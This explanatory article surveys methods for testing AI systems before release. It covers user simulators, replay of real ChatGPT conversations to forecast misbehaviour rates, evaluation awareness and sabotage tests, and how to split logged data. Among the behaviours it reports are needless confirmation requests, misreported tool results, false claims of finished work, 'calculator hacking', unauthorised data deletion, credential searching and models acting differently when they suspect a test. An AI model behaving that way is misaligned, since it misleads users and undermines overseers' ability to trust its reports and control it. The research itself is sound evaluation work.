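Replacing the check with a language model's ratings introduces other errors. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the survey. On a three-point scale from "no" to "yes", it rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did, but rated task completion slightly lower. The interface may have contributed to the gap in human resemblance. It showed participants some of the agent's intermediate steps, and several participants said these made its replies seem long-winded.

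### Testing the tests of simulators

Developers who use a simulator need a way to tell whether it is good enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether existing methods can detect a bad one. They started from real sessions in which people and agents had built web apps, documents and designs together, and had a simulator replay the user's part with new agents. They then introduced ten faults, one at a time, such as telling the simulator to pursue a different goal, stop early, approve broken work, or favour one agent by excusing its errors. They counted a fault as detected if at least one of a method's scores fell reliably.

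Of the four existing methods, two detected six faults, one detected five, and one, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, detected none. This result doesn't show how well the whole index works, because the researchers did not test the parts that compare success rates and ratings, and they used the behavioural part on a very different kind of work from customer service. It does show that comparing a simulator's average habits with people's can miss serious faults, since a simulator can ask for the wrong thing in messages with a natural tone and length.

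All four methods missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. This fault matters most to a developer choosing between agents, because it increases $e_a$ for one of them. A customer who is warm towards an agent looks normal in any single conversation, so the bias appears only when someone compares that customer's standards across agents.

Some scores were higher when the simulator was faulty. For one method, VISTA, the researchers compared groups of normal conversations with groups in which the simulator was told to approve broken work. Even VISTA's best score rated the faulty groups higher about 99% of the time. Stopping early also made the simulator look more realistic on some of the researchers' own measures, because it normally wrote more messages than people did and stopping early brought its total closer to theirs.

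Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a method for checking simulators that compares the ranking of agents, users' overall habits, and each user's goals and requirements. It detected all ten faults it was tested on, but the researchers had chosen those faults themselves. It was also weak at picking out individual bad conversations. For five of the faults that affect single conversations, a cut-off that let through 5% of the faulty replays kept only 10% of the normal ones. To detect favouritism, the method needs a trustworthy, separate ranking of the agents. A developer can use it to check a simulator on agents that people have already compared, but it gives no direct assurance about a new agent.

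They also applied the method to six simulators and 351 sessions from 348 real users, who were working on their own projects and not playing a part. A language model inferred from users' replies how satisfied they were with each of nine agents. The simulator whose ranking of the agents was closest to the real users' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.67 with it and put 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator with the highest overall score, which also counts realistic behaviour, had a correlation of 0.44, with 10 pairs in the wrong order.

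A simulated user can fail to distinguish between agents that perform differently. In one pair of conversations, the simulated user asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the two images, while the other wrote instructions that the user could paste into a separate image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

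## Forecasting ChatGPT's misbehaviour from earlier conversations

A company whose chatbot already has users can test its next model without simulating users. It can replay old conversations by keeping the text up to one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next response. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used this method, which they call deployment simulation, to forecast how often new versions of GPT-5 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They then compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

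### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is due to replace it. The researchers pick users' messages at random from GPT-5.2's conversations and have GPT-5.4 respond to each. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model then checks each response for 20 known faults. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with a violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model has not finished. The share of responses with a given fault is the forecast rate of that fault.

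After the release, the same grader checks a sample of real responses. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they respond.

The same grader labels both sets, so a forecast can look accurate even if the grader is not. If the grader flags three times as many responses as it should in each set, both rates are three times too high and still match. A match shows that replay predicts the grader's labels, but not that those labels are correct.

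The researchers made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, though nobody on the team had looked at the results.

### Typical messages and messages that caused trouble

The main alternative to replay was Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the safety of new models. Both tests use messages that users typed, but replay selects them at random, while OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts messages because earlier models had responded badly to them.

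Selecting challenging prompts greatly raises failure rates. GPT-5.1 produced harassment in response to 29.4% of the challenging prompts for that category, but in only 0.07% of its responses in real use. A developer can still use such a test to see whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, if the two rates rise and fall together.

A new model can do better than an old one on a test made up of deliberate provocations and still misbehave more often overall. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a provocation. The old model misbehaves on 10% of provocations and on 10 in 100,000 other messages, which makes about 20 in 100,000 overall. The new model halves the failure rate on provocations but doubles it on everything else, so its overall rate is about 25 in 100,000.

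Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of help for violent wrongdoing also rose on the challenging prompts, from 1.8% to 4.1%, but fell in real use, from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. Replay correctly indicated a fall, from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine faults that both cover, across three model changes. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common.

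| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Neither method was much better than a coin toss on the smaller changes. The challenging prompts missed six of the larger changes, three of which concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replay predicted 9 of the 10 larger changes correctly and the challenging prompts predicted 7, which is weak evidence of a difference. The extremism misses still count as failures of the test, because the rate of extremist content rose and fell from model to model, though it never exceeded 5 in 100,000 responses. Across all 20 faults, including those with no challenging prompts, replay predicted the direction of 84% of the larger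 changes.

### Forecasts of the rates themselves

Replay also estimates how common each fault will be. Over 60 combinations of fault and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, where an error of a factor of two counts the same for rare and common faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

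Common faults tend to stay common from one model to the next, which makes these results less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and actual rates, calculated from the published figures, is 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast gives 0.87, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 in both cases.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the previous model's rates, and the results did not support it. To score a forecast $p$ for a fault that the grader found in $K$ of $N$ responses, they used

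$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big],$$

where lower is better. A common fault counts for more than a rare one with the same proportional error. Replay had the better score on 11 of the 20 faults but a slightly worse average (p = 0.66). A few faults with large errors or large changes explain most of this.

| Fault, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
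|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's most useful success was forecasting the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. However, it forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they rose by a fifth. These two results nearly cancel out in the total score, and the large error on calculator hacking makes the total unfavourable to replay. The registered analysis was more favourable because a transcription error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7.

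Replay scored better than the challenging prompts on six of nine faults (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmed, because they had to correct a mistake in the rival forecasts after seeing the results. Results on challenging prompts are also difficult to convert into rates. For each fault, the researchers fitted a line to just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts on non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

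Replay's forecasts were closer to the real rates than the previous model's rates were for 8 of the 11 faults whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but a developer can't know before release which faults will change, and so needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. According to the published rates, replay predicted a change from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight faults, and the real rates of five of them moved in the predicted direction.

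Comparing one replay with another is safer than comparing a replay with real use. For harassment, the replay rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, below the real rate of 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, below the real rate of 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have suggested a fall of a third, while comparing the two replay rates would have suggested almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise of 13%.

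### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on replayed GPT-5.1 responses, it detected calculator hacking, so OpenAI would have known about the problem before release. This is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the period, so it is the only positive test of the audit. For GPT-5.4, they already knew what to look for, but the forecast was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong.

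There are two possible reasons for such an error. GPT-5.4's users may have sent different messages from GPT-5.2's, or the replay software may not have reproduced the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these by replaying its own conversations. Let $r(5.4)$ be the real rate and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ the rate when GPT-5.4 responds to conversations from GPT-5.2's users. Then

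$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed messages}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay conditions}} .$$

If the replay conditions were perfect, the last factor would be 1. Changed messages accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 for any fault, so the replay conditions must account for a factor of at least 8 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was replay software that differed from ChatGPT's own, and they have since replaced it. A fault that depends on a browser tool is probably more sensitive to such differences than one that depends only on text. The two factors can also act in opposite directions, so a forecast may be accurate only because two errors cancel.

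The small effect of changed messages favours replay, since engineers can improve the software but can't stop users' messages from changing. However, the study covers closely related models in one product, and a major new feature could change what people ask for much more. The median fault's rate also varied more from week to week under one model than between consecutive models, although OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may have caused some of the weekly variation. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

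### Tests that models can recognise

A test set can also mislead because the model can recognise it as a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, a safety test will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests included SWE-bench, which uses real issue reports, so authentic wording alone does not prevent the model from recognising a test. The model relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users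 who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

This experiment did not include the challenging prompts. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests use real traffic and largely avoid the problem, so recognition probably does not explain why the challenging prompts predicted changes poorly.

The detector's figures show how well GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it thinks about being tested while it works or acts differently as a result. The researchers therefore also searched its written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 wrote in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs that its alignment was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and never in tests of ability, such as a mathematics competition. It could recognise a mathematics test almost every time, but it had no obvious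 reason to get the answers wrong.

OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that an older model, o3, sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning, and that such thoughts causally affected how often it misbehaved. Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, because the model may misjudge what the test rewards and conclude, for example, that it should obey a dangerous instruction.

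The same post also measures "metagaming", a broader habit in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Training changed many things at once, so these figures don't show that one caused the other. They do rule out correcting test results by simply adding a few points of misbehaviour to every test that the model recognised.

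A model may also recognise a test without revealing this in its written reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models as they read real users' messages and benchmark questions. Given one input of each kind, a simple measure of this activity would identify the benchmark question more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to one benchmark contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal measure hardly predicted which responses would contain one. The measure may partly reflect differences in the kind of text rather than a belief about being tested. However, when the researchers artificially strengthened the internal signal associated with tests in four of the models, those models mentioned being tested more often.

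### Realistic surroundings and unusual tasks

Replaying real conversations makes a model less likely to recognise a test, but some dangerous situations rarely occur in those conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of the coding agent Claude Code. One language model plays the user and invents the results of the agent's commands, while the model under test acts as the agent.

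To check the imitation, the researchers reran tasks from their own staff's real Claude Code sessions in it. They then showed models one real transcript and one imitated transcript and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When sabotage scenarios replaced the ordinary tasks, the models could again identify the test, because the scenarios looked suspicious even though the surroundings were convincing.

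Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a test's results less when it comes from the task than when it comes from the surroundings. If a company really did ask a model to help retrain its own replacement, the model might suspect a test there too and behave as it had in the simulation. But the model would never encounter a fake-looking file system in real use. The argument holds only if the company would give the model such tasks about as often as the test does.

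They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which included GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. With reasoning enabled, the early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 17.1% of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. A model that would sabotage research only when it was confident that it was unobserved could have passed. Replaying ordinary conversations would not catch such a model either, unless some of them gave it an opportunity to sabotage research.

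### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models of the time and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 respond to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would have more of a given fault in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would be right in 50%.

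That is a surprisingly good result for conversations two or three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study with five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the old messages even prompted calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. Conversations can therefore reveal a fault in a new model even if they took place before the fault existed. Individual forecasts can still be far off, as the range that contains 95% of them extends to errors of about 11 times.

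WildChat is weakest on faults that arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most connected with such work. The weakness is plausible, but its size is unclear because this figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment faults, most of which are those six.

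Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. In Williams and colleagues' study, the average error on misalignment faults was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

A public set lets anyone test any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic conversations that test for serious misconduct. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.93, although the WildChat inputs came from users and Petri's came from a language model.

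This agreement is higher than for most of the search queries in earlier sections, but the source of the inputs may still matter, because the two tests are meant to measure different things. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up or goes along with a bad request. If so, Petri's overall score is weaker evidence about rare, serious misconduct than one would expect from its scenarios. The models also came out over a long period in which alignment scores were improving, and the resulting wide range of scores raises the agreement, as it did for the TREC systems.

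### Whose conversations are missing

The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and the coding agent Codex. For technical reasons, it also excluded all conversations with attached files.

These exclusions probably remove much of the expert use. A lawyer who wants a contract checked will usually attach it, and a scientist will usually attach a table of results. A hospital is likely to have a business account or use a product built on the API. The forecasts could therefore be wrong for expert use even if they are accurate for the remaining conversations. A company that serves mainly professionals would have to replay its own logs, including the attached files.

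Each replay also covers a single response, so it can't show whether the new model recovers from its own mistakes, a limit that de Vries and colleagues pointed out. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they give no details. The limit is most likely to affect estimates for faults that build up slowly. One candidate is encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the chatbot, which replay estimated at 10.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 32.1.

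A replay will usually miss very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. It therefore still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe failures. These tests may be poor at forecasting how often a failure will happen, but they can show that a model still fails in a situation where one failure would be too many.

### Replay in later system cards

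OpenAI has since extended replay to coding agents, where a single response can involve hundreds of commands. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to online services. A judge then tried to pick the real session from pairs containing one real and one simulated session. Without these resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

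The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 included forecasts for both ChatGPT and OpenAI's own coding work. For ChatGPT, OpenAI compared a replay of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a replay of its predecessor, a comparison that avoids the harassment problem described above. It forecast that the new model would make about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay software had changed too much. Forecasts are much less useful when nobody can check them, and frequent improvements to the method make this likely to happen again.

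For coding, the replay indicated that Sol would perform seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. This supports the method, though the card gives no figures for the comparison, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol itself.

The September card for GPT-6 Astra compares it with Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra also committed fewer milder faults, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

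Astra also showed more evaluation awareness. Its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. This is reassuring only if models usually write down their suspicions, and Heidari and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they do. The ChatGPT study found a close match between replay and real use, but only for GPT-5.2, an older model, in ordinary chats. Checking Astra's reasoning in real coding sessions would show whether it suspects a test just as often there or whether the simulated tools make it suspicious.

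## How to hold out user-typed data

When a company tests a system on its own logs, choosing held-out messages at random can split a conversation between the development data and the test. For example, a lawyer using a drafting assistant might ask for a confidentiality clause and then type "same but for contractors". The first message could land in the development data and the second in the held-out split. Both messages are real, but the test would then include a conversation the developers had already partly used. When a customer uses the system, the developers will never have seen part of the conversation in advance.

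A random draw from the logs is a fair sample of that period's messages if the developers never use the rest. The score on that sample becomes too high if they train a model on the other messages, put them in a store of examples that the system searches, or keep rewriting the system's instructions until it handles the logged conversations correctly.

### Matching the split to the deployment question

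| Held out | What development can still contain | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages | Other parts of the same conversations | None that a deployment poses |
| Whole sessions | The same users' other sessions | How well will it serve known users in a new session? |
| Whole users | Their colleagues' sessions | How well will it serve a new user at an existing customer? |
| Whole organisations | Other customers' sessions | How well will it serve a new customer? |
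| Later dates | Everything earlier, from anyone | How well will it do next week, with whoever turns up? |

The law firm's lawyers share templates, client names and abbreviations, so holding out one lawyer's inputs still leaves much of that lawyer's language in the development data. This split is suitable for estimating how well the system will work for the firm's next recruit, but it overestimates how well the system will work at another firm. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, likewise concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the test.

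Developers often need to combine the rows. To predict how the assistant will serve known users next week, they should hold out each user's latest sessions, because holding out random sessions lets them develop on things the user typed afterwards. A date cut alone does not hold out users. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgages had records on both sides of a date cut. A chatbot's regular users will also have sessions on both sides. Developers can use one split to measure how the assistant serves both known and new users if they report the later sessions separately for users who appear before the cut and users who don't.

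The date matters because traffic changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. The rates of most faults in ChatGPT also changed from week to week while the model stayed the same.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) found that random splits overestimated how well models would perform on new samples of similar text in all seven language tasks it tested. A model that detected swapped words made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, but only 45% fewer on new books. Four of the seven new samples came from a different source or a separately collected test set, which may explain part of the drop. The other three differed from the training data only in date, and their drops were smaller. For example,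 the reduction in errors for sorting news headlines by topic fell from 68% to 62%.

Later data are not always harder. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to classify newspaper articles about economic policy, and the model's F1 score was 77.5 on a random split and 77.2 on a split by date. In advertising, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that random splits overstated the performance of click-prediction models when the test period began on one day, but hardly at all when it began on another. A developer therefore can't correct a random-split score by subtracting a standard amount, and has to run the split by date to measure the difference.

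Søgaard and colleagues also made the test data deliberately unlike the training data. This brought the estimates closer to the results on new samples, but they were still too high on four of the seven tasks. Software now automates this. *Splytters* (2026) offers 31 ways to divide a dataset, and in its demonstration the same simple classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. Such splits are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't correspond to any particular group of future users, so neither the 59% nor the 98% is a forecast of how the classifier will perform in use.

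### Recurring authors

If the same people wrote both the development data and the test, a model can do well by learning their habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using questions by hired writers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person had written 24% of the examples. When the researchers tested a model on questions by people who had contributed nothing to its training data, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size, with a drop for all five groups of writers they tried.

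Those writers might have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training data while keeping the size of the training data constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had the skill to answer them but hadn't learned the writer's habits. The same was true of a second dataset, but not of a third, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. The researchers recommend that nobody write examples for both the training data and the test.

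This effect is less of a concern for developers who use a large model without training it on the logs, but it persists in models trained on users' choices. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. In one dataset, the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people wrote about the same topics as everyone else, in similar English, but nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment. Holding out a few people from each round would not test how well the model performs on people recruited in a third.

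New users may be harder to serve than known ones, so a gap in scores between the two groups does not prove that a model has learned its known users' habits. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on choices from Chatbot Arena. It correctly predicted 83.0% of choices by users in its training data and 81.0% of choices by new users, for whom it received only a few examples each. But an existing reward model that the researchers left unchanged also did worse on the new users, with 76.9% against 80.3%. The 2-point gap is therefore not evidence that learning users' habits inflated the trained model's score. Running an unchanged system on both groups as a control takes little extra work, and developers could also do this with splits by organisation or date.

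Splitting by user has little downside when most people appear only a few times. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), one release of Chatbot Arena data has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. The same data are poor for testing how well a system serves returning users. Only 131 users remained after the researchers filtered the data for a benchmark of personalised models.

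### Repeated and overlapping inputs

Users repeat their own prompts and each other's. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates from about 197,000 single-turn conversations on Chatbot Arena, they lost 20% of the prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Splitting the data by user or date doesn't remove these repeats. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), which uses logs of real chats, 61% of the held-out harassment requests repeated a prompt from the files the researchers had already explored. The effects they were trying to confirm were smaller on new prompts.

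Exact copies are easy to find by comparing text, and even well-known datasets are worth checking. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found that 134 of the 1,000 test conversations in DailyDialog were also in its training data. Partial copies need more care because comparing complete texts misses them. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test split that shared no complete text with the training data, but each of its 114,321 items reused a training phrase that determined the right answer. This was in the project's records from the first version, but nobody had read that line.

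Deleting all repeats from the held-out data can make a test slightly underestimate a system's performance. If 7% of next month's prompts will be repeats, a system that handles familiar prompts well will serve those users better, but a test without repeats won't measure that benefit. A developer can keep the repeats and report two scores, one for all held-out messages and one for those with no close match in the development data. The first estimates performance on real traffic, and comparing the two shows how much of that performance depends on repeated prompts.

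Parts of one conversation overlap even when no two messages are alike. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, studied systems that look up labelled examples when some of those examples come from the conversation under test. Two language models saw the four most similar examples and predicted what kind of act came next, such as a question or an offer. The previous turn is often among the most similar, so a model can copy its label. Copying helps when the speaker does the same thing again and hurts when the speaker does something else.

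In recorded meetings, letting earlier turns into the pool typically made the right answer 13 times as probable for one model when the act was repeated, and about 40% less probable when it changed. These gains and losses largely offset each other, so overall accuracy moved by only −5 to +4 points across the models and two datasets. A leak can therefore change which requests succeed with little effect on average accuracy. Amini and colleagues deliberately introduced the leaks into clean datasets, so these results don't show how common leaks are. Of the 78 studies of this type they also reviewed, 4 had split conversations into pieces before dividing the data, and 22 did not clearly state how they had divided it.

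### Training on arena conversations

A test split can contain no copies of training examples and still come from the same population as the training data. Singh and colleagues tested how much training on data from the same population helps a model. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then judged whether each version's responses were better than those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that the arena's operators had selected from users' prompts.

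| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the arena. The experiment clearly shows that arena data help on arena prompts. But a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether they help elsewhere, because a model could become much better at conversation without learning more facts. The arena data may also have contained better responses than the other training data, which would have helped on any chat test. Running the three versions on prompts typed into a different chatbot would show how much of the gain transfers.

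The arena's operators dispute the figure. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they object that ArenaHard is a static set of 500 items with a language model as judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the arena itself. They are right about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena's rankings, but a correlation among existing models need not hold for a model trained to suit the arena. (Both sides have an interest. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which enters models in the arena, as they disclose.)

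The static test is the relevant case for a developer dividing a log, because a held-out split is also a fixed set of prompts from the same population as the rest. A high score on the split is a fair forecast for that population but weak evidence about any other. A company that trains on its current customers' conversations therefore needs to test on inputs from outside that group before it promises a new customer the same results.

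### How much evidence clustered questions carry

Several questions from one person tell a developer less than the same number from different people. If a system fails on one of a student's abbreviations, it will probably fail on the next. The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of language models, is the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}} .$$

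Here $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ is the average number per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two questions from the same person. If $\rho$ is 0, every question counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, each person counts once, however many questions they wrote.

The Warsaw survey collected 322 questions from 89 students, an average of 3.62 each. The correlation between questions from the same student is unknown, but if it were 0.1, the design effect would be $1 + 2.62 \times 0.1 = 1.26$, and the 322 questions would give about as much precision as 255 independent ones. The margin of error on a score near 50% would grow from 5.5 points to 6.1.

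A few prolific users can reduce the evidence a test set provides without changing the average number of questions per user. Suppose 80 students had written 2 questions each and the other 9 had written 18 each. The total and the average would be the same, but half of the questions would come from 9 people. With unequal groups, $m$ should be the average over questions rather than people, $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number from person $i$. Here $m$ is 10.05, so the design effect is 1.9 and the test set provides only as much evidence as 169 independent questions. Capping the number of questions per user avoids most of this loss, but it under-represents the heaviest users.

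Correlation between responses reduces the effective sample size more when testers sample many responses to each prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026) had 2,400 responses, 20 for each prompt, and the measured correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258. The 2,400 responses therefore gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Adding prompts would have increased precision far more than adding responses to each prompt.

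Holding out whole users shrinks an already small sample. A fifth of the Warsaw students would be about 18 people with 65 questions. At the same assumed correlation, those questions would carry as much information as about 52 independent ones, and the margin of error would be around 14 percentage points. Developers can rotate the held-out group so that each person is in the test set once. They should also cluster standard errors by person, applying the method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found in simulations that correcting the sample size is not enough, and that intervals must also account for the small number of people.

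### Telling two splits apart

To test whether synthetic and user-typed inputs differ, a developer who has both can train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learns from some inputs of each kind and then scores the rest by how synthetic they look. Each user's inputs should again all go in either the training set or the scored set. Otherwise, the classifier may succeed by recognising individual users.

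The usual measure of how well a classifier tells synthetic inputs from user-typed ones is the AUC, the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen user-typed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

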